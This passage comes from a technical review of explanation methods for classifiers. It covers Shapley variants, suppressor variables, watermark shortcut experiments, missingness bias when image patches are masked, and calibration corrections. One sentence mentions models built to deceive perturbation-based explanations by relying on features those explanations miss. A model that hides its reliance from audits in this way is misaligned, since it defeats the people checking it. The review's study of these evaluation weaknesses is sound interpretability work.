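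Gnasso argues that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better for every purpose. Earlier in 2026, other researchers had derived confidence intervals for summaries of interventional values, and Gnasso derives them for an observational measure of a feature's importance over a whole dataset. One simulation used the model *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between *x*₁ and the unused feature *x*₂. The term 2*x*₁ contributes 4 to the variance of the output. Knowing *x*₂ alone accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, and the Shapley calculation gives *x*₂ half of this amount, so its observational importance is 1.28. Its interventional importance is zero. With 500 examples, *x*₂ was significant in all 60 runs of the observational test and in 5% of runs of the interventional test.

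A statistically significant importance therefore doesn't mean that the model uses the feature. The 95% intervals for the correlated pair were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 77% of runs for *x*₁ and 70% for *x*₂. More data didn't solve the problem when correlations were about 0.9, and Gnasso recommends grouping such features. The method isn't ready for heatmaps, because neighbouring pixels are often at least that closely correlated and it needs a lot of computation beyond about a hundred features.

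Whether the choice affects people's decisions is a separate question. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than seeing no explanation did. Participants rated one interventional version the clearest, though it creates some of the least realistic inputs because it draws each missing feature separately, ignoring even the relations among the missing features. Observational values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% without improving accuracy.

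These results concern usefulness and plausibility, and a faithful explanation may not help someone who is already good at the task. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to predict the Shapley values so that they could produce explanations quickly, and these networks identified the correct top feature about 80% of the time for standard interventional values but only 63% for observational ones. The cases were tables of financial and medical records, so analysts might respond differently to heatmaps.

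## Can a classifier rely on a feature that is unrelated to the label?

In the copy example, observational values gave credit to a feature that the classifier never reads. Conversely, a classifier can depend heavily on a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the classifier uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

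### Cancelling noise

Suppose a model estimates the severity of a lung disease from two patches of an X-ray. Disease makes the lung patch brighter, but so does the scanner's brightness setting, which varies from film to film. The second patch lies in a corner outside the body, where only the setting matters. Let *z* be the severity and η the effect of the setting, both measured from their averages and independent of each other. The two patches are

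*x*₁ = *z* + η

*x*₂ = η

The corner patch says nothing about the disease, yet the best model subtracts it:

*f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*

This model is always exactly right. If *z* and η are normally distributed with variance 1, the best estimate from the lung patch alone is *x*₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/2. Using the corner patch alone gives an error of 1, the same as guessing the average severity for everyone.

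Take a patient with *z* = 1 and η = 2, so the patches are 3 and 2 and the score is 1.

| Patches kept | Interventional score | Observational score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lung | 3 | 1.5 |
| Corner | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional version replaces a missing patch with its average, 0, because *f* is linear. The lung patch adds 3 and the corner patch adds −2 in either order, so the attribution is (3, −2). In the observational version, a lung brightness of 3 implies an expected severity of 1.5, and the corner patch alone implies nothing. The Shapley values are

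φ₁ = ½ · [ (1.5 − 0) + (1 − 0) ] = 1.25

φ₂ = ½ · [ (0 − 0) + (1 − 1.5) ] = −0.25

With observational values, the corner patch gets no credit when it is added first, but it gets some when it is added second because it corrects an estimate that was too high. Switching from interventional to observational values therefore reduces the suppressor's credit here but doesn't remove it.

For other patients, the suppressor can dominate the attribution. With *z* = 1 and η = −1, the patches are 0 and −1. The interventional attribution is (0, 1), so the heatmap would highlight an empty corner and not the lung. This accurately describes the calculation, because the lung patch has average brightness, and it can be inferred only from the corner that the film is dark and the lung is brighter than it should be. The observational attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

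If the label has only two values, −1 and 1, the first patient's observational attribution becomes about (0.998, 0.002), because a lung brightness of 3 almost determines the class. The second patient's attribution stays at (1/2, 1/2). The observational credit a suppressor gets therefore depends on how ambiguous the rest of the image is.

### Which methods give suppressors credit

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for a two-class version of this problem. The first feature is the label plus noise and the second is noise only. The two noises have a correlation of *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. The best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio

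*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* · *s*₁ / *s*₂

so it ignores the suppressor only if the noises are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, one of the paper's settings, the ratio is −1.01. The suppressor then has slightly more weight than the feature that carries all the information. In other settings it has more than twice as much, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem.

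Most of the methods they analysed give the suppressor non-zero credit. These include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP, and counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. A few methods give it exactly zero. One of these averages the score over all inputs that share a feature's value. That average is always 0 for the corner patch, whatever its brightness, because the brightness setting is unrelated to severity. The methods that give zero credit all use statistics of the training data, whereas most of the others depend mainly on the model.

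Tests that remove features support the methods that give credit to an unrelated feature. In the X-ray example, deleting the corner patch from the formula leaves *f* = *x*₁, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. Deleting the lung patch instead raises it to 2, so a tester would conclude that both patches matter.

The formulas explain an earlier experimental result. In 2021 the same group built a linear benchmark with 64 features, designed so that each feature's relation to the label was known. According to Wilming and colleagues, most of the methods tested on it highlighted suppressors as important.

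### What readers take "important" to mean

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this makes popular attribution methods unfit for most of the jobs people give them. When a map marks a feature as important, readers assume that the feature is informative about the label. The paper turns that assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property:

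if the method marks *x*ⱼ as important, then *x*ⱼ and the label are not independent

Any method that credits suppressors violates it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that doctors could compare LIME's explanations with their medical knowledge to decide whether to trust a prediction. A doctor who saw the empty corner highlighted would probably reject a model that makes no errors. A researcher looking for disease markers could make the opposite mistake. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution then credits age. The researcher might then look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease.

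Audits for bias can go wrong in the same way, because a model may use a protected attribute to remove its influence. Suppose an applicant's test score is ability plus an advantage from coaching that one group tends to receive, and a hiring model uses group membership to subtract that advantage. Its output is then unrelated to group. If an auditor had group membership removed because an explanation gave it credit, the resulting model would favour the coached group.

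Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which even the direction of a feature's attribution can mislead. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the patient ate 20 units and under 0.1% if the patient ate 100, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore show high carbohydrate intake as evidence against diabetes. That is correct once the glucose reading is known, but a reader could easily conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

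### Is the map wrong, or the reader?

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor. Changing the corner patch in the X-ray file from 2 to 0, without changing the lung, raises the score from 1 to 3. The patch's attribution of −2 matches its effect on the score. The model's own coefficients, 1 and −1, give the same numbers, so the problem isn't specific to post-hoc explanations. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses this match with the coefficients to defend SHAP.

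Recent work on attribution often takes this view, though usually without suppressors in mind. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) warns that a large attribution to promotions means the forecasting model relies on promotions, not that promotions cause sales. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics that summarise a complicated function, so someone must still work out separately what the summary means for a human question.

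Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They write that most attribution methods aim to find the features "actually used by a model", but they also say that suppressors cast doubt on what "using a feature" means. In their version of the noise-cancelling example, they say that changing the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true if the change happens in the world. If a technician turns up the scanner's brightness, for example, both patches get brighter and the score stays the same. But changing the suppressor in the file does affect the output, as the edited corner patch shows. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a real object and the numbers fed to a program applies here too.

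If another hospital crops its films or prints a label in the corner, *x*₂ no longer tracks the brightness setting and the model's errors return. A developer would want to know that the model depends on the corner before using it there. A heatmap that left out the corner because it is unrelated to disease would hide this dependence.

The reply is right about faithfulness, because a map that highlights a suppressor can be entirely accurate about the model. But Haufe and colleagues show that nobody can infer from such a map that a highlighted feature is informative about the label. This warning is stronger than the usual one that correlation is not causation. A reader who accepts the sales study's caveat can still assume that promotions and sales are correlated, whereas with suppressors even that assumption can fail. Blaming readers for the inference is also a weak defence when a method's developers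 invite it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that researchers state which reading of an explanation they evaluated and justify it for the intended use, which would at least make clear the difference between describing the model and identifying informative features.

### Requiring association has its own costs

Some researchers have tried to build methods that satisfy the association requirement. The simplest, called Pattern, replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the X-ray example, the covariance with *z* is 1 for the lung patch and 0 for the corner patch, so the suppressor is no longer highlighted. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces PatternLocal, which extends the idea to single predictions by non-linear models. According to Haufe and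 colleagues, PatternLocal has improved results on non-linear benchmarks.

But two other small examples show that covariance with the output isn't the same as use by the model. In the first, the correlated pair from the previous section, the model reads only *x*₁. In the second, the label is 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1 (the XOR rule), and the model computes it correctly.

| Model and input | Interventional | Observational | Covariance with output |
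|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₂ is the noise in *x*₁, at (3, 2) | (3, −2) | (1.25, −0.25) | (1, 0) |
| *x*₁, where *x*₂ is unused but has a correlation of 0.8 with it, at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0.8) |
| XOR of two coin flips, at (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, covariance and observational values both assign substantial credit to a feature that the model ignores. In the third row, covariance assigns no credit to either feature, although these are the only features the model uses.

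XOR is a problem for the association property as well as for Pattern. Neither flip is associated with the label, since the label is 1 half the time whatever either one shows. A method that satisfies the property would therefore have to rate both flips as unimportant. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at features one at a time is not enough, because some features are informative only in combination. Their example, the product of two flips that are each 0 or 1, doesn't quite show this, because the product can be 1 only when the first flip is 1. This matters for images, where a single pixel or small patch may mean little until other parts are visible.

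Their solution, cc-Shapley, considers features together but treats the context as something an experimenter sets instead of observes. It scores breakfast by measuring what breakfast reveals about diabetes when someone fixes the patient's glucose at a given level. Fixed glucose is no longer evidence of anything, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method still corrects for breakfast when it scores glucose, and it credits the improvement to glucose. Martin and Haufe find that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast negative credit in this example.

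However, these values describe how features relate to the label, not what a particular classifier computes. Like other causal values, they also require a causal diagram. Martin and Haufe point out that such a diagram assumes each variable has the same meaning throughout the dataset. This assumption usually fails for images, where the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a rib in another.

### Maps that barely depend on what the model learned

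We can defend the map as faithful for the noise-cancelling model because we know the model's formula. For a trained image classifier, we have to check that a feature gets credit because the model relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, report an experiment that casts doubt on whether this is true for several methods. They started from a well-known case in which a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class than the other, and people took the heatmap as proof that the method could expose shortcuts.

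Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 4,800 images of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the label but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. In the third, the training images had no watermarks. The AUC of the networks trained with the shortcut fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which shows that they used it. The networks trained on balanced watermarks stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

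They then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. The methods were Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and three that pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer. In all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the network had learned it as a shortcut or as balanced noise explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

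If maps showed mainly what was informative about the label, the shortcut networks' maps should have stood out, but they did not. This is a problem for the association reading. It is also a problem for the claim that the maps are faithful, because networks that differed greatly in how they relied on the watermark got similar maps. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which has no access to any network. Clark and colleagues note that the same resemblance had appeared in earlier work on XAI-TRIS, an image benchmark that extended the group's tests to non-linear problems with Tetris-like shapes.

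The experiment doesn't prove the maps unfaithful, because a network can depend on a watermark without using it as a shortcut. The balanced networks may subtract the watermark, and the measure ignores the sign of the credit, so it can't distinguish subtracting the watermark from relying on it. The networks trained without watermarks were also affected by them, with AUC falling from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. A stricter test would compare each map with the change in that network's score when the watermark is removed. None of the five methods hides patches, so the result doesn't directly apply to occlusion or KernelSHAP.

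In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures were unchanged and accuracy was about the same, but the gradient-based SHAP and one of the backward-passing methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on images that included watermarks. The baseline may be part of the reason, because an all-zero baseline is black under the usual encoding and white under the reversed one, and a pale watermark differs much less from white than from black.

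## What goes wrong when parts of an image are hidden?

The choice of colour matters even more for occlusion, LIME and other methods that hide patches, because they run the classifier on images partly covered with that colour. A photograph with black squares on it is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the squares themselves change the classifier's output, the heatmap shows that change as the importance of whatever they cover.

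### What a square adds

Covering patch *i* takes away the patch's content, but it also puts a square in the picture. Let *f*₋ᵢ(*x*) be the score the classifier would give if it could simply ignore patch *i*. The drop that occlusion measures is then

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with a square over *i*) = [ *f*(*x*) − *f*₋ᵢ(*x*) ] + [ *f*₋ᵢ(*x*) − *f*(*x* with a square over *i*) ]

The left bracket is the effect of losing the content, which most readers want to know, and the right bracket is the network's reaction to the square that covers it. We can measure only their sum, because an ordinary convolutional network needs a full grid of pixels and cannot ignore a patch.

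Suppose a pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.9. Losing the lesion would cost 0.3, and losing a rib would cost nothing. But the classifier also lowers its score when it finds a hard edge that could belong to an implant, by 0.1 for a black square on dark lung tissue and by 0.5 for a black square on a bright rib. Occlusion then gives the lesion 0.4 and the rib 0.5. White squares reverse the contrasts, so they give the lesion 0.8 and the rib 0.1. Each map correctly records how the score responds to squares of one colour, but neither shows what the lesion and the rib contribute. (If every square had the same effect, it would add the same amount to every patch, and the ranking would survive.)

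Hiding part of an image can sharply change a real classifier's output, even when the object stays in view. In one example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a network gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the right class. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 in one of LIME's masked images, which greyed out the background but left the car visible.

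Agarwal and Nguyen also collected the network's top label for each of 100,000 masked images that LIME made from 200 photographs. About 20.5% of the labels were jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), three of the 1,000 classes. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the network gave almost no probability to the right class whichever patches LIME hid, and its top label was "paper towel" for four of the five examples shown. When all the scores are close to zero, LIME fits its linear model to small accidental differences, so the heatmap for this photograph changed with each new set of random masks.

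A mask can also keep a classifier's score from falling. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the whole bird in 1,000 photographs, and a network still named the right class for 13.3% of them when the fill was grey, compared with 8.9% when a generative model filled the area with background. The grey area keeps the bird's outline, which may help the network identify the class. Random noise keeps the same outline, but the network was right only 4.4% of the time with it, so the fill matters as well as the shape.

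### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem and measured it systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. They compared two networks of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and it can process any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they could therefore drop the tokens of the removed patches without putting anything in their place.

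When half the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, which are mostly background. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, its new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones. When the transformer's prediction changed, it usually moved to a related class, for example from flatworm to sea slug.

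Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found further evidence that the pattern of the mask causes the loss of accuracy. Their ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster when they blacked out random patches than when they started with the most salient ones. If lost content were the main cause, masking the salient patches first should have lowered accuracy faster. But salient patches lie close together, so masking them leaves one dark area, whereas masking random patches leaves scattered black squares that look like a crossword.

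Jain and colleagues got similar results with other convolutional networks, with irregular super-pixels, and with grey, random colours or noise instead of black. The effect was weaker for very large patches and for blurring, but blurring hides less. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the network's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32.

This damage can distort the results when people use masks to test what a network relies on. Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs to find out whether a network needs a person in the picture to recognise other objects. The ResNet's list of other objects changed more than the transformer's. An analyst who used only the ResNet with black masks could easily overestimate how much it relies on people.

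### One prediction, eight mask colours

Jain and colleagues then made LIME maps with eight mask colours, one for each way of setting red, green and blue to zero or full strength. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's maps agreed little more than random maps would, so changing the mask colour could largely change which patches ranked as important for the same prediction. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were accurate.

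Better evidence comes from removing the patches that a map ranks highest and counting how many predictions change. Four kinds of map were tested on each network: its own LIME maps, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. On the ResNet, all four changed about the same share of predictions, and maps from Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks did no better. On the transformer, its own maps changed the most predictions, followed by those of its copy, while the ResNet's maps and the random maps changed few.

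The ResNet result means that nobody could have used this test to tell a good map from a random one. It doesn't prove that the ResNet's maps were worthless, because the test blacks out patches too, so the same bias affects how it scores heatmaps.

The comparison also changes both the network and the removal rule. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it was affected less than the ResNet but more than when they dropped its tokens. Some of the transformer's advantage therefore doesn't come from dropping tokens.

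### From "tumor" to "healthy"

Transformers can still make serious errors when patches are blacked out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but when they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it left out the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. A perturbation method would count those irrelevant patches as evidence for "tumor". This error is harder to notice than ImageNet errors such as labelling a flatworm "crossword puzzle", because "healthy" is a believable label for a brain scan.

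Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ *q*ₖ · log( *q*ₖ / *p*ₖ )

Here *p*ₖ is the share of whole images that the classifier assigns to class *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share after each patch is hidden with a fixed probability. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the shares are the same. If the classifier labels half of the whole scans "tumor" but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

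The measure detects a skew towards some classes, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If masking turned every "tumor" prediction into "healthy" and every "healthy" prediction into "tumor", each class could still receive half the predictions, and the measured bias would be zero. The measure can also count reasonable changes as bias. When the squares cover the tumor, "healthy" may be the best answer from what remains.

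Their correction, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its logits. If *z* is the list of logits for a masked image, the corrected list is

*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

where *W* is a square table of numbers and *b* is a list of offsets. With the four classes of the brain-scan dataset, that makes only 20 numbers to learn. MCal chooses them so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's own prediction for the whole image. The fitting problem is convex, which means that any solution the optimiser settles on is as good as any other it could have found. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of hidden patches, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

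Suppose the "tumour" logit minus the "healthy" logit is 2 on the whole scan, −1 when squares cover some irrelevant patches, and −3 when the same number of squares cover the tumour. The probabilities of a tumour are then 0.88, 0.27 and 0.05, so hiding the irrelevant patches lowers the probability by 0.61 and hiding the tumour lowers it by 0.83. If the correction adds 2.5 to the difference whenever that many patches are hidden, the masked probabilities become 0.82 and 0.38, and the drops shrink to 0.06 and 0.50.

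On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias and often beat both retraining and changing the architecture. Its advantage over retraining seems to come from using many specialised corrections, since a single correction for all masking levels usually did worse. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in a network's outputs rather than a deep fault in what it has learned.

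It is less clear how much the heatmaps improve. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP maps got better sufficiency scores after the correction. But MCal learns to preserve the original prediction when patches are missing, so the score should fall less whichever patches a tester keeps, and even random maps might score better. Sridhar and colleagues also found that, after the correction, removing the top-ranked patches lowered the score less, which they count as robustness. But the size of that drop is also the heatmap's comprehensiveness score, where larger is better.

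If a correction of this kind only adds an amount that depends on the number of hidden patches, it shifts every patch's Shapley value for the logit equally and doesn't change the ranking. The table *W* can do more because it combines the logits of different classes. But if a square over a rib and a square over a lesion produce the same logits, their corrected scores will also be the same.

### Unreliable probabilities

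Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether classifiers are calibrated on masked images. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They replaced parts of ImageNet photographs with zeros and measured the calibration error at different levels of masking. The largest error was 0.418 for a ResNet-50 and 0.262 for a vision transformer, where zero is perfect. The error tended to grow as they hid more of the image, although the ResNet's error was largest when they hid little.

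Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, divides all the logits by a single number fitted on ordinary images. It raised the transformer's largest error to 0.306. ReCalX, a method from Decker and colleagues, instead fits a separate number for each range of masking levels, using 200 images with ten masked versions at each level. It cut the largest errors to 0.013 and 0.008.

They also prove how calibration affects importance averaged over a dataset. Define the importance of a set of patches as how much the classifier's average loss falls when it sees those patches instead of a fully masked image. Then

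importance = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the predictions for fully masked images are from the true class frequencies. The information term measures how much the predictions from the visible patches reveal about the label. A set of patches can therefore look unimportant just because the classifier's probabilities are badly scaled when it sees only those patches.

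For a single heatmap, the theory gives much less. Decker and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between an attribution and the one a perfectly calibrated model would get is at most

2 · (largest calibration error) + √( 8 log(1/δ) )

For 95% confidence, the square root alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference is at most 4. The bound therefore rules out nothing for a Shapley map, even if the calibration error is zero.

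The evidence that ReCalX improves single heatmaps comes from experiments. ReCalX made maps more stable under tiny changes to the input. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that it also raised the correlation between one network's Shapley maps and human attention from 0.164 to 0.240. A closer match to human attention makes a map more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful, and a stable map can be wrong in the same way every time. Calibration compares predictions with correct labels, so it doesn't directly measure whether a map shows what the classifier uses.

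ReCalX and MCal also fix different things. ReCalX divides the logits by a positive number, which never changes which class comes first. It can make a classifier less confident that a masked scan is "healthy", but it can't restore the label "tumor", and it doesn't change Sridhar and colleagues' measure.

### Four remedies compared

Researchers have tried changing the masked image, the training, the way the network handles gaps, and the output.

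| Remedy | What it fixes | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Unnatural colours and edges | The inpainter redraws the hidden object | A generative model and slower maps |
| Training on masked inputs | Unfamiliarity with masks | The new classifier may use different features | Retraining and some accuracy |
| Leaving patches out inside the network | The need for a fill | The shape of the gap can still be a clue | Access to the network's internals |
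| Correcting the output | An average skew or poor calibration | Reactions to particular masks remain | Sample images and access to the logits |

Inpainting works best when the hidden region is small and its surroundings show what should replace it. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square across 1,000 photographs, filling it with either grey or inpainted content. When the square was outside the object's bounding box, grey changed the predicted probability by 0.09 on average and inpainting changed it by 0.04. But when they used the inpainter to keep a bird and replace everything else, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Methods that look for a small region sufficient for the prediction also need to fill in everything outside that region.

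In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared ways of filling the hidden parts of a photograph of a band-aid. LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fills, which included black and several averages of nearby colours, but it did with a newer inpainter called LaMa. In a photograph of rose hips, however, the mask left a thin rim of the fruit visible, and LaMa used it to paint the fruit back in. Widening the mask by 8 pixels solved this. Even a perfect mask wouldn't solve the deeper problem discussed earlier, that realistic filling moves a map towards observational importance.

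Inpainting doesn't reliably make maps more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps varied less between random sets of masks when an inpainter filled the gaps. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite, with an agreement of 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with the older inpainter. The two studies used different networks and measures of agreement, and ordinary LIME filled each hidden super-pixel with its own average colour in one and with grey in the other. The older inpainter's images scored worse on a standard measure of realism than the ones with flat colours. LaMa's scored much better, but LaMa took about 12 seconds per map, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME.

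The most detailed evidence on training with masked inputs comes from text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave classifiers a second copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its words removed and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal rules. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 0.7 points, and the paper's supplement reports results ranging from no loss on a fact-checking dataset to a loss of about 1.5 points on one about medical evidence. Jain and colleagues saw a similar benefit for images. After they trained a ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its LIME maps beat random ones in the removal test.

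Hase and colleagues also compared five removal rules on classifiers without this training. Hiding words from the attention mechanism or replacing them with a special mask token affected accuracy least. Filling the gaps with words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This may be partly because a fluent substitute can change a sentence's meaning, which would lower accuracy even if the new sentence is not off-distribution.

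Dropping the tokens for hidden patches needs no retraining, but it works only for transformers. Balasubramanian and Feizi built a counterpart for convolutional networks called layer masking. It carries the mask through the network and, at each layer, extends the visible region slightly past its edge with averages of neighbouring values, so that no hard border forms. With half the image missing in random patches, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy, though transformers were still more robust. In a transformer, the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the outline of the gap is still available to the model in principle.

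### Is it still the same classifier?

If a hospital uses one classifier and an analyst explains a retrained copy of it, the heatmap may be accurate for the copy but wrong for the original. Jain and colleagues raise this objection to retraining, as do Balasubramanian and Feizi.

Suppose the original pneumonia classifier uses only the hospital token. Hiding half the patches while training the copy often removes the token, so the copy can make fewer errors by learning to use lesions as well. A map of the copy might then highlight both, and the analyst would wrongly report that the original classifier uses lesions.

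Hase and colleagues accept part of the objection and use it against a common complaint about masking, that with off-distribution inputs we can't tell whether a score fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. They argue that there is no such ambiguity for one trained model, since the features changed and so did the score, and that a model for which masked inputs were in-distribution would be a different model.

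Their own argument against masking an ordinary model is that people expect a heatmap to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and its predictions are explained by replacing the word with a mask token. The explanation depends on the score for the mask token, which never appeared in training, so that score comes from accidents such as the network's random starting values. Ordinary training data doesn't constrain scores on such inputs, which is also why perturbation explanations can miss a feature that the deceptive models mentioned earlier use.

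Hase and colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier on masked inputs from the start. This answers the objection if people actually use the mask-trained classifier, because the heatmap then describes the system in use. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a classifier someone else has already built.

Correcting the output raises a milder version of the problem, because the map then describes the network together with its correction. The network's weights stay the same, and Decker and colleagues argue that their kind of rescaling preserves the information in its predictions, but MCal can change the predicted class. The uncorrected occlusion map already shows exactly how black squares change the original score, so a correction can only make it less accurate for that purpose. A corrected map may come closer to showing whether the tumour mattered, but confirming that takes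 a test that doesn't depend on the same black squares, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swaps of one ordinary marker for another.

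## Do heatmaps find the right feature when the classifier's reliance is known?

To avoid depending on black squares, researchers can build or train a classifier so that they know which parts of the image it can use, or must use, and then check whether the heatmap marks those parts. Judging maps by eye can't replace this test because the network may not rely on the object that people expect, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out.

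These tests are only as reliable as our knowledge of what the classifier uses. We can be most certain when part of the image is disconnected from the score, because that part can't influence it. Training a network on a planted mark gives less certainty, since the network might learn to use something else.

### Regions the network cannot use

In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four photographs into a two-by-two grid. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own output layer, so the score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They scored each map by

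localisation = positive attribution in the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 1/4.

On two ImageNet networks, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly, and occlusion did well. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Most of its variants did the same, but Layer-CAM did not. RISE located the right photograph in about half the cases. Its maps were noisy in the rest because pixels in the other photographs often shared a mask with pixels that mattered. RISE also gives an ignored pixel the average score instead of zero, which probably lowered its result further.

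The methods that passed were almost certain to pass, because changing a disconnected pixel never changes the score, so its gradient and the drop from covering it are both zero. Exact Shapley values would also pass, by the null-player axiom. But the test doesn't measure whether a map credits the correct parts of the right photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a map that put all its credit on that photograph's top-left pixel would score 1.

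When the photographs were left connected, pixel-level gradient maps put positive credit outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it. Some of that credit may be accurate, though. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occlusion credited the second dog, which did affect the first dog's score in the connected network. Credit outside the right photograph is definitely an error only when the photographs are disconnected.

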